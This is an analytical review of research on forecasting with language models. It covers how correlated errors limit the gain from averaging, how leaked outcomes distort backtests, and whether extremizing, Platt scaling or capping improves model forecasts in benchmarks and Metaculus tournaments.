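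How strongly people's errors correlate depends on the task. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, found a correlation of only 0.16 between people's errors when they estimated the dates of historical events. Averaging 48 people's estimates reduced the error from 186 years to 79. When people gave probabilities for soccer results, the correlation of their deviations from bookmakers' odds was 0.90, and averaging 31 people's probabilities reduced the deviation by only 12%.

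| Whose answers | Task | Errors in common | Worth of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated | Fermi estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| One person, asked again at once | World statistics | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| One person, three weeks later | World statistics | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Different models | Fermi estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Different people | Historical dates | 0.16 | 5.3 |
| Different people | Soccer probabilities | 0.90 | 1.1 |

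The last column applies the same formula to every row. The table shows that a human crowd can be much more diverse than a collection of models, but is not guaranteed to be. Because the tasks differ, the table cannot show how people and models would compare on the same questions.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared people and models on the same items. The task was to say how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it, and the target was the spread of labels that a large group of people had given. The combined labels of 32 models came about as close to this target as those of 2.3 to 3.8 people. However, this comparison favours people because human labels define the target, so an error that the whole human crowd makes counts as correct.

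People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to attempts to make their errors less alike. Keck and Tang told some people to rely on intuition and others to analyse each question carefully. Mixing the two groups reduced the correlation between errors to about zero for historical dates and to 0.41 for soccer, and a mixed crowd of 48 missed the dates by 52 years instead of 79. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the members of a mixed-model team different estimation methods. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the number of methods tested. Making the models' choice of words more random increased the spread of their answers about fourfold but changed a team's error by roughly 1% at most. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) also rejects assigning different strategies to repeated attempts at competition mathematics.

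### Mistakes that look random and repeat

Schneier and Sanders claim that models make mistakes at seemingly random times. The claim is hard to reconcile with these results, unless it describes only how the mistakes look to a person. If the 15 models in the Colombian study had spread their errors randomly over the 305 questions, there would have been about three questions that every model answered correctly. There were 95, so the errors were concentrated on particular questions.

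A person would still have trouble predicting which questions those were. Average accuracy ranged from 0.71 in procedural and administrative law to 0.81 in labour law, so knowing the subject helps only a little. In the Fermi study, the size of the true answer explained only about a sixth of the shared error. The remaining mistakes may look random to someone who sees each question once, but the same model repeats them, and other models often make them too.

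Asking the same question repeatedly, as Schneier and Sanders suggested, is therefore a weak check, since a model that gives the same answer thirty times may be repeating one mistake. Rewording the question, which they also recommended, might work better. In the Fermi study, a revised prompt reduced the average error of the six models tested on both versions, but it also told them to break the problem into parts and check their units, so the improvement may have come from those instructions rather than the rewording.

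### What the correlations cannot show

A correlation between the errors in two sets of answers shows that they tend to be wrong on the same questions, but this could have several causes. The models may have learned the same false fact from similar text. The question may be ambiguous or leave out information needed to answer it. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case the models agree because they are right.

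Fortuna and Bertalanič found some faulty questions, as did Manrique and colleagues. The Fermi study flagged 29 of its 529 questions because the models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. The researchers could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 changed the typical shared error by only about 5%, so wrong keys were not the main cause of that error. Some of the hardest Colombian questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Correcting the models' answers would not fix such questions.

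Evidence is mixed on whether models with a common origin share more errors. Kim and colleagues found more overlap between models from the same company, but in the Fermi study models from the same family were hardly more alike than others. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that received the same further training with different random seeds. When they judged other models' answers, their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A common starting point may therefore increase the overlap, but it does not make two models' errors identical.

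*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that doctors and models can both fixate on a first impression, a bias called anchoring, yet make errors on different patients. However, models trained on medical text may have learned the rules of thumb that mislead doctors, which would lead both to make the same mistakes. A hospital that wants a model to catch its doctors' errors therefore needs to test both on the same cases.

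## Forecasting tests on resolved questions: extremizing and recalibration

Researchers can test a correction in days by asking a model to forecast events whose outcomes they already know. They pick questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, limit its searches to articles published before a chosen date, and score the forecasts with and without the correction. Both scores start from the same forecasts, so any difference comes from the correction.

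### How outcomes leak into the test

The design fails if the model can find out what happened. Date filters on search engines are unreliable, mainly because publishers update pages after posting them. When Alur and colleagues searched for news about the fashion company Tapestry with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, the search service returned the share price from July 2025, which came from a live widget on the page. They estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing every flagged response changed their system's score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, 17% of the searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, so the researchers dismissed its apparently record score.

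A small share of leaky search results can affect many questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had a second model recheck a forecasting agent's search results for leaks. The model flagged only 1.5% of the results, but 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search had at least one flagged result.

Leaks can also make extremizing look better than it is. Suppose events that a model puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, so stretching its forecasts by √3 makes them worse. Now suppose leaked hints raised a fifth of its 70% forecasts to that level, and all of those events happened. The observed frequency becomes 76%, just above the break-even point of 75.6%, so extremizing improves the test score.

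Outcomes in the training data can also make a model look underconfident. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff, but for only 44% of later ones. Its forecasts were not significantly more extreme on the earlier questions. When a model is right more often on earlier questions without being more confident, a correction fitted to those questions could make forecasts more extreme when they don't need to be.

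### The strongest case for the human correction

Alur and colleagues reported the clearest success. They ran OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each of 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Each run did its own searches. The mean of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. They then compared several corrections.

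| Correction | Fixed factor of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression fits a rising series of steps instead of a smooth curve. For the third column, the researchers corrected the forecast for each question with a function fitted on all the other questions. The two fixed corrections use the same factor, derived from theory, but extremizing stretches the mean of the log odds and Platt scaling stretches the plain mean.

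Extremizing improved the score by 4.8% and fixed Platt scaling improved it by 5.6%. The second figure may overstate the effect, because Alur and colleagues give the same score, 0.1076, for their complete system, in which a supervising model reconciles the ten forecasts before the correction. Compared with the supervisor's uncorrected forecasts, the correction improved the score by 4.4%, from 0.1125 to 0.1076.

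Most of the gain came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, and the next largest share came from those between 20% and 40%. Extremizing hardly changes a forecast near 50%, and a confident, correct forecast has little room to improve.

The researchers attribute the underconfident forecasts to hedging and found that changing the prompt did little to reduce it. In one example, o3 had to estimate the chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It calculated a chance above 99% that the record would survive any given week, but answered 97% to allow for unlikely events. This is clearly hedging, though it adds at most 0.0009 to the Brier score. Their other example, which asked whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, is less convincing. The model found a base rate of about 61% and answered 60%. The index did rise, but one outcome doesn't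 show that 60% was too low. The improvement in the middle of the scale is better evidence that the forecasts were underconfident.

In hindsight, the best slope for the system was 2.27, which turns 70% into 87%. The best slope for the median forecast of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on the same questions was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Both sets of forecasts were too close to 50%, so a correction designed for people moved the model's forecasts in the right direction but, if anything, not far enough. The difference between the slopes may be specific to this set of questions.

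Extremizing makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse, as Alur and colleagues warned. For example, a forecast of 30% for an event that then happens drops to 19%. In their system, the gains outweighed such losses because its forecasts were usually on the right side.

### The same factor on GPT-5.1

Yuan and colleagues applied the factor of √3 to GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, after the model's training data ended. The model also had access to search. The correction raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

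The change of model may not be the only reason for the reversal. Alur and colleagues stretched a combined forecast, while Yuan and colleagues stretched individual ones. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 reduced the score by 6.6%, so the individual forecasts contained considerable noise, and stretching amplifies noise along with any real information. James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a common centre, improved the score by 0.9%. Stretching the average of ten runs would show how much of the harm came from noise and how much from the model's calibration.

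Yuan and colleagues also checked whether forecasts for related events were consistent. For example, if exactly one of several candidates must win, their probabilities should add up to 100%. Stretching increased violations of this kind by 28%. It can also create violations in consistent forecasts, because it pushes probabilities away from 50% however many possible outcomes there are. If three candidates have equal chances, each should get 33.3%, but stretching by a factor of √3 lowers each forecast to 23.1% and the total to 69%.

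### Models without search

The models in Douven's study had much less evidence. Fifteen models, from small ones that run on a personal computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities for statements from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without searching the web. For the main comparison, Douven used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

Douven compared the plain mean of the probabilities with the mean of their log odds, which is usually more extreme. For the ten cloud models, the plain mean scored 0.312 and the log-odds mean 0.360, where lower is better. For the five local models, the scores were 0.340 and 0.378. All four scores were worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

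The models' forecasts carried almost no information about which events would happen. Given one statement that turned out true and one that turned out false, the plain mean of all 15 models would rate the true one higher 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. When forecasts carry no information, events happen at the same rate whatever the forecast. That rate was 47% here, so the further a forecast was from 47%, the larger its expected error. If the cloud models' forecasts were as uninformative as the whole group's, their scores imply that the plain mean was typically about 25 percentage points from 47%, and the log-odds mean about 33.

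Douven did not test extremizing with a factor above 1. The log-odds mean uses a factor of exactly 1 and is more extreme only because of how it averages. Still, a larger factor would very probably have worsened these scores by moving uninformed forecasts even further from 47%.

Learned weights did better than any simple average. Douven trained a logistic regression on 160 earlier questions to combine the 15 forecasts, using a weight for each model. It scored 0.241 on the 94 later questions, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those models lowered the combined forecast. Douven concluded that the regression was exploiting differences between the models' errors. The regression also ranked the statements better, placing a true statement above a false one 63% of the time.

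Most of the improvement in the Brier score, however, required no such skill. The regression beat the plain mean of all 15 models by 0.072, and always saying 50% would have beaten that mean by 0.063. Douven also found a formula based on only two models that scored 0.243. It can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, which prevents the large errors that made the plain mean so poor.

### Gemini, Kimi and a rule that could only shrink

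Murphy's agent searched for evidence, kept a written summary of it, and combined five runs on each question. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, Platt scaling produced no statistically significant gain on 400 ForecastBench questions. The test should have favoured Platt scaling, because Murphy fitted it partly on other forecast dates and horizons for the same questions.

Preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did find small gains. Murphy measured them on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the agent had the market's forecast and 1.48 when it did not. Near a score of 70, one point equals about 0.006 on the Brier score, so these gains would be similar in size to those in Alur and colleagues' test. Murphy suggests that the market's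 forecast already gives the agent a good starting point, which leaves less to correct.

Murphy also tried a pooling rule that multiplied the mean log odds of the five runs by a factor, which was smaller when the runs disagreed. The factor could not exceed 1, so the rule could pull a forecast towards 50% but could not extremize it. Murphy chose the factor by cross-validation, which tests each setting on questions left out of the fitting, and the selected factor was exactly 1. This is evidence against shrinking but not against extremizing, because the result would also have been 1 if the best factor had been 1.5. The Platt scaling test is more informative about extremizing because its slope could exceed 1.

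Murphy's work also points to failed runs as a cause of averages that are too close to 50%. When a run fails, for example because the network times out, the software may record a forecast of 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the plain mean drops to 86%. The log-odds mean drops only to 91%, and multiplying the mean log odds by 1.25 restores 95% exactly. An analyst who saw only the averages could mistake this fault for hedging and keep the correction after the software was fixed.

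Calibration also differed by question source within the benchmark. Forecasts were overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A simple statistical method, rather than the language model, produced the DBnomics forecasts because the model handled seasonal data poorly. A single correction for the whole system would therefore have mixed the errors of two forecasting methods.

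### A correction in the opposite direction

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, built a system that shrinks forecasts toward 30% instead of extremizing them. Several copies of one model each receive some shared articles and some that no other copy receives. The copies exchange arguments and sources, and the system averages their final forecasts. It then halves the average's distance from 30% if the average is above 30%, and reduces that distance by a fifth if it is below. An average of 70% becomes 50%, whereas Alur and colleagues' correction would have raised it to 81%.

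For a forecast of 70%, this rule improves the expected score only if such events happen less than 60% of the time, while stretching by √3 improves it only if they happen more than 75.6% of the time. Li and colleagues chose their rule because forecasts that leaned towards "yes" were overconfident on questions where most events did not happen. They also fitted Platt scaling to the 250 Polymarket questions in their own benchmark and got a slope of 0.562, which also makes forecasts less extreme.

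The system deliberately gives each copy evidence that the others lack, so the result is surprising if one expects private evidence to leave an average too close to 50%. But the copies share much of that evidence before their final forecasts, which weakens the case for extremizing. Averaging also doesn't remove their common tendency to overrate "yes".

Li and colleagues chose the rule's settings on the same 250 questions, then applied them unchanged to 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. On the FutureX questions, the system's Brier score was 18% better than its strongest competitor's. This figure is for the whole system, including the division of evidence and the discussion, so it doesn't measure the effect of the shrinkage alone.

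### Moving a fitted correction to new questions

A correction fitted on one set of questions can help much less on another. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on an older forecasting benchmark, the score on ForecastBench improved from 0.1140 to 0.1104, about half the gain they got by fitting it on ForecastBench itself. Isotonic regression kept only about a seventh of its gain. It can fit almost any rising pattern in the data, including accidental ones, while Platt scaling adjusts only a slope and an offset. The fixed factor of √3 did better than either, but it happened to suit this model.

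In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found that a correction that improved one model's forecasts on two sites made them worse on a third. They asked several models for probabilities on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and the answers were overconfident. Platt scaling, fitted on earlier questions from the same sites, improved Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.129 and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 0.158 to 0.142 (lower is better). But on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251, and isotonic regression worsened it to 0.244.

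The correction may have failed on Kalshi because events happened at a different rate there than on the original sites. On those sites, the corrected Qwen forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 83% of questions, though they ranked events by likelihood only moderately well. This suggests that one outcome was much more common than the other, so a correction could do well by shifting forecasts towards it. On Kalshi, the corrected forecasts were on the right side for only 60% of questions. If outcomes there were more evenly balanced, the same shift would have made the forecasts worse.

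Dai and colleagues also trained a small language model to correct forecasts. It takes the question and the original forecast and produces a range of plausible probabilities, whose mean becomes the corrected forecast. They trained it on both outcomes and human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of market prices on Polymarket. Because the correction depends on the question, it can raise one 70% forecast and lower another, which Platt scaling cannot do.

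This correction improved Claude Sonnet 4's score to 0.125, compared with 0.128 when the researchers trained the correction on outcomes alone. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.133 and 0.135. The version trained on human forecasts also improved Qwen3-32B's score on Kalshi from 0.238 to 0.228. Human forecasts therefore helped as training data, though the correction could achieve most of the gain on the original sites without them. Training on human forecasts in this way does not assume that models make human errors, because the correction learns from the model's own forecasts.

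Recalibration cannot supply evidence that the original forecast lacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared recalibrating individual weaker models with combining the forecasts of two models. In each of 16 groups, the researchers applied Platt scaling to each weaker model and selected the one that then scored best on the test questions. That model matched or beat the best pair in only two groups, even though the researchers had used the test results to choose it.

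### Which forecasts gain from a correction

The scores below are comparable only within a row, because the questions differ.

| Forecasts | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with search, mean of ten (Alur and colleagues) | Platt scaling, fixed at √3 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| GPT-5.1 with search, single forecasts (Yuan and colleagues) | Platt scaling, fixed at √3 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |
| Ten cloud models without search (Douven) | Log-odds mean instead of plain mean | 0.312 | 0.360 |
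| Qwen3-32B, original sites (Dai and colleagues) | Fitted Platt scaling | 0.158 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi (Dai and colleagues) | Same fitted Platt scaling | 0.238 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3-32B trained to forecast, original sites (Dai and colleagues) | Fitted Platt scaling | 0.137 | 0.138 |

Evidence matters because it helps a forecaster get onto the right side of 50%. If all forecasts are either 70% or 30%, stretching them by √3 helps only when more than 75.6% are on the right side. The plain mean in Douven's study was on the right side 51% of the time, so stretching had little chance of helping. In a small live test by Alur and colleagues, search improved their system's score on 64 markets from 0.361 to 0.100.

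However, access to evidence does not guarantee that stretching a model's forecasts toward 0% or 100% will help. GPT-5.1 could search the web, and the models in Li and colleagues' system had relevant articles. Stretching helps only if the model is less confident than its accuracy justifies.

The best evidence that a model's training also matters comes from studies that tested several models on the same questions. In Murphy's tests, Kimi K2.5 seemed to gain from Platt scaling while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Dai and colleagues included a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on the outcomes of real events. Its uncorrected score of 0.137 was better than the ordinary version's score after Platt scaling, and Platt scaling made it slightly worse. Training had apparently removed most of the error that Platt scaling could correct.

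The results on Kalshi show that a correction can also fail when the model stays the same and the questions change. Anyone who wants to use √3 should therefore test it on recent forecasts that the same model made with the same search tools on similar questions. If events that the model puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, the tester needs about 270 resolved forecasts near 70% to put the break-even point of 75.6% two standard errors away. Douven had 94 uncontaminated questions in total, and even the 498 in Alur and colleagues' test were spread across the whole range of probabilities.

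## Live forecasting tournaments: recalibration and capping

When a model forecasts an event that hasn't happened yet, the outcome can't leak into its training data or search results. Metaculus therefore runs tournaments in which AI systems (bots) forecast questions that are still open. In the spring 2026 season, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a new question opened every two hours and closed an hour and a half later. The season had 297 scored questions and 173 bots. Ten professional forecasters, picked by Metaculus for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions.

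A season of a live tournament yields only a few hundred questions, whereas Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 1,587 at once. Developers also choose their own models, search tools and corrections, so a bot that stretches its forecasts may differ from other bots in many other ways. An analyst can isolate the effect of a correction by applying it to forecasts that the bots have already submitted.

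### Recalibrating submitted forecasts

In a review of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) reports such a test on forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant, though Metaculus calls them small. The gain on yes-or-no questions is more than three times the 0.0049 that Alur and colleagues' finished system gained from a fixed factor of √3. If Platt scaling had made the bots perfectly calibrated, a gain of 0.016 would mean their original forecasts typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points.

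The review gives neither the fitted slope and offset nor the result of any test on later questions. The correction may have stretched the forecasts, shrunk them, or moved them all towards "no", and each would point to a different error. If Metaculus scored the correction on the same forecasts it used for fitting, some improvement was almost certain, because the fitted correction could have been no change at all if no other setting improved the score.

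Overfitting probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because Platt scaling has only two settings to fit and the two seasons had roughly 440 yes-or-no questions between them, judging by the tournament sizes in Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* and its report on the following quarter. It is less clear whether the same settings would suit newer models or different questions, since Dai and colleagues' correction helped on two forecasting sites but did harm on a third.

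### What bot makers reported about capping

A cap replaces any forecast beyond a chosen limit with that limit. With limits of 3% and 97%, a forecast of 99.9% becomes 97%, and a forecast of 70% stays the same. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* collected answers from 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.48 between capping and tournament score, the strongest for any practice in the survey.

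This correlation doesn't show that capping caused the higher scores. Developers who add a cap may also test and research more carefully. The groups were also small. Of the top 15 winners, 47% (7 bots) capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the lower half (4 of 14).

The relationship had disappeared by the next season. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers the spring 2026 tournament, reports a correlation of −0.03 between capping and score across 41 bots. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the autumn one, because the spring sample included bots that won nothing. But the correlation between explicitly calculating base rates and score also fell, from 0.38 to 0.02, which suggests the autumn survey was a poor guide to what works in general.

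Bots that extremized their forecasts tended to score lower in the spring, with a correlation of −0.30. This could easily be chance, since Metaculus tested 33 features and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The survey also doesn't record how strongly each bot extremized or whether its developer had first checked that the forecasts were underconfident.

Developers' accounts in Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* are mixed. One developer finished 20th in the autumn with a simple bot and about 63rd in the spring after adding extremizing, but had also added several other features. Another abandoned both extremizing and hedging halfway through the season because they seemed to distort the forecasts. A third switched to Claude Opus 4.6 mid-season and found it overconfident. Any extremizing that had suited the earlier model would have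 made the overconfidence worse.

### Why a cap and a stretch can both help

Capping makes forecasts less extreme and stretching does the opposite, but they mostly affect different forecasts. In Alur and colleagues' test, stretching helped mainly with moderately confident forecasts, which a cap at 97% doesn't change. The cap limits the damage when a bot is nearly certain and wrong.

Such errors often come from misreading the question. Metaculus' review describes bots that assumed an open question had already been resolved and gave near-certain forecasts. One developer lost 90 points because the bot failed to assume the event had not yet happened. Clearer instructions can prevent a misreading once it is known, but a cap also protects against unforeseen ones.

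The scoring rule makes this protection valuable. Metaculus' tournament score rises and falls with 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability that a bot gave to the actual outcome. Lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 97% reduces the score by about 3 points if the event happens and raises it by about 340 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 116 such forecasts is wrong. With the Brier score, which penalizes confident errors less, the threshold is about one in 65.

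One confident error can erase a season of gains, as Metaculus suggests, for a bot that averages one point per question. Such a bot would earn 297 points in a season like that of spring 2026, so a loss of 340 would wipe them out. The same loss would be about 6% of the 5,442 points that the winner, GreeneiBot2, earned.

Platt scaling can't easily replace a cap, because it applies the same slope to every forecast. Suppose a bot hedges on most questions but occasionally misreads one and answers 99.9%. Correcting the hedging requires a slope above 1, which makes the misread forecasts even more extreme. A few large losses could pull the fitted slope below 1, which would make the hedging worse. If a cap limits those losses, the slope can be chosen to suit the other forecasts. The cap has to be applied after Platt scaling, because multiplying the log-odds by √3 would move a forecast capped at 97%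 back up to 99.8%.

### A lean towards "yes"

Symmetric caps and stretches don't remove a general tendency to forecast that events will happen. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found signs of this tendency in twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked each model for three forecasts on each of 31 open questions from Metaculus. The mean forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the events (45%) happened. The researchers compared this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

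If such a model gives 60% to events that happen 45% of the time, it needs an offset, because stretching would make the error larger. The mean forecast was 12 points higher than the share of events that happened, and lowering every forecast by that amount would improve the Brier score by about 0.015. This is close to the whole gain that Metaculus got from Platt scaling, so a lean towards "yes" could explain that gain even if the bots were neither hedging nor overconfident.

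The 2024 evidence for the lean is limited because it comes from only 31 questions. With so few, chance alone would typically move the share of events that happen by about 9 percentage points. The models' 1,007 forecasts don't reduce this uncertainty, since they all concern the same 31 outcomes.

At least some later models still lean towards "yes", and Li, Tao and colleagues had to design their 2026 system around this. The tournament results don't establish how common the lean is. In spring 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", but Metaculus' report doesn't give the bots' average forecast for comparison. Metaculus also tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which may hide a lean towards "yes".

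### Correcting only one side of a comparison

Recalibration can change who wins a comparison between models and people. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, Phan and colleagues' forecasting system scored 0.0999 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, which put it ahead. Metaculus notes that the crowd's forecasts had no such correction. The system's lead is therefore weaker evidence of superior forecasting than it appears.

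Alur and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. The final correction improved their system's score from 0.1125 to 0.1076, which moved it from just behind the median superforecaster forecast (0.111) to just ahead. But they also found that the best slope for the superforecasters was 1.72, so stretching those forecasts by √3 would have improved their score too. This is a reason to doubt that the system would have stayed ahead if both had received the correction.

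Someone choosing between two forecasting services can reasonably compare their final forecasts, including any corrections. But a test of whether models understand events better than people should either leave both sets of forecasts uncorrected or recalibrate both on earlier questions. The correction was invented for human forecasts, so neither comparison should apply it only to the models' forecasts.

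Metaculus also cites Phan and colleagues' improvement as evidence for Platt scaling, although in its review it doubts the underlying test because later articles may have leaked into the searches. Such leaks can exaggerate the benefit of stretching, so the result adds little to the case for the correction.

Comparisons can also favour people. One reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that ForecastBench compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which gave only the humans the benefit of averaging.

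### How bots compare with professionals now

Metaculus' spring 2026 comparison treated bots and professionals more evenly. It took the ten bots that had done best on other questions and, for yes-or-no questions, used each team's median forecast. But the professionals had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half.

For an event that happens, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals' probability. A negative score means the professionals did better.

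| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals' remaining lead was not statistically significant, but nine of the ten individually ranked above every bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a similarly close result from that season's Metaculus Cup, where people took the first two places and a bot came third.

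The professionals outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This could happen if the professionals were more confident. If the professionals say 90% and the bots say 80%, the bots score about 12 points lower than the professionals when the event happens and about 69 points higher when it doesn't. If that explains the pattern, the professionals' extra confidence improved their overall score very little, and moving the bots' forecasts closer to 0% or 100% might not have helped much either.

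By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. It planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, unlike its usual teams.

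Many of the questions also come with a prediction-market price, which both people and models could see. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they had received and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than those prices. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate, though the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters came close.

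Providing the market price raised the scores of ForecastBench's own baseline models from 51.5 to 68.1 on a difficulty-adjusted version of the Brier Index. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. A model that stays close to the price takes on much of the market's calibration. A slope fitted to its forecasts would then partly correct the errors of human traders, and could be wrong for the same model on a question that has no market.

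## Confidence tests on questions with known answers

When questions have an answer key, researchers can immediately compare a model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy. Psychologists have tested people this way for decades, and their findings led to recalibration.

### Human confidence on hard and easy questions

People's confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder. In 16 experiments from the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to choose between two answers and say how likely they were to be right. Average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% across the experiments, but average confidence ranged from 65% to 86%. People were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect.

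Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On easy quizzes the students averaged 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. On hard ones they averaged 0.71 and thought they had scored 1.50.

The hard-easy effect can arise without vanity. A student leaves a quiz with only a rough impression of how it went, so a sensible estimate lies between that impression and the score the student expected beforehand. That estimate is too high if the quiz was surprisingly hard and too low if it was surprisingly easy. The same reasoning applies to any judge that knows its own accuracy imperfectly, so a language model could show the effect without having learned it from human text.

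People also give ranges that are too narrow. Moore and Healy cite earlier studies in which ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so less than half the time. In their own experiment, students' 90% ranges for quiz scores contained the actual score 73% of the time and were too narrow at every level of difficulty. Someone correcting human judgments can therefore nearly always widen a range, but needs to know how hard the questions were before adjusting confidence in a single answer.

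### Ways to measure a model's confidence

A user can measure a model's confidence by asking how sure it is, looking up the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer, or asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree. In its history of the field, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2022 in which suitably prompted models stated well-calibrated confidence. Later work found that post-training on human ratings distorted token probabilities, which gave researchers another reason to ask models directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training is consistent with this history.

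Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing. Once it has written "therefore the answer is C", the token C is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) got lower calibration error by averaging token probabilities over the whole solution, because wrong solutions contained slightly less probable tokens.

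Stated confidence has a different fault, which is that it clusters on round numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 91% of the stated figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models and under 1% for token probabilities. Even so, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models that allowed a comparison. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well the two measures separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence did better in four of seven tests on reasoning models, but token probabilities did better in models that don't reason first.

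*CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence given before an answer estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence given afterwards estimates whether that particular answer is right. A model that solves 60% of similar problems should give 60% beforehand, but it might reasonably give 95% or 10% once it has produced a solution. A correction fitted to one kind of confidence doesn't suit the other.

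When a model repeats the same mistakes across draws, the agreement among its answers makes it look too certain. This happened with the models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi study. An analyst who used the spread of those models' answers to measure uncertainty would typically get ranges less than a third as wide as needed to account for the errors.

### How far confidence departs from accuracy

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. But most models were underconfident on the easy sets, which covered school science and SAT reading passages, and many were badly overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

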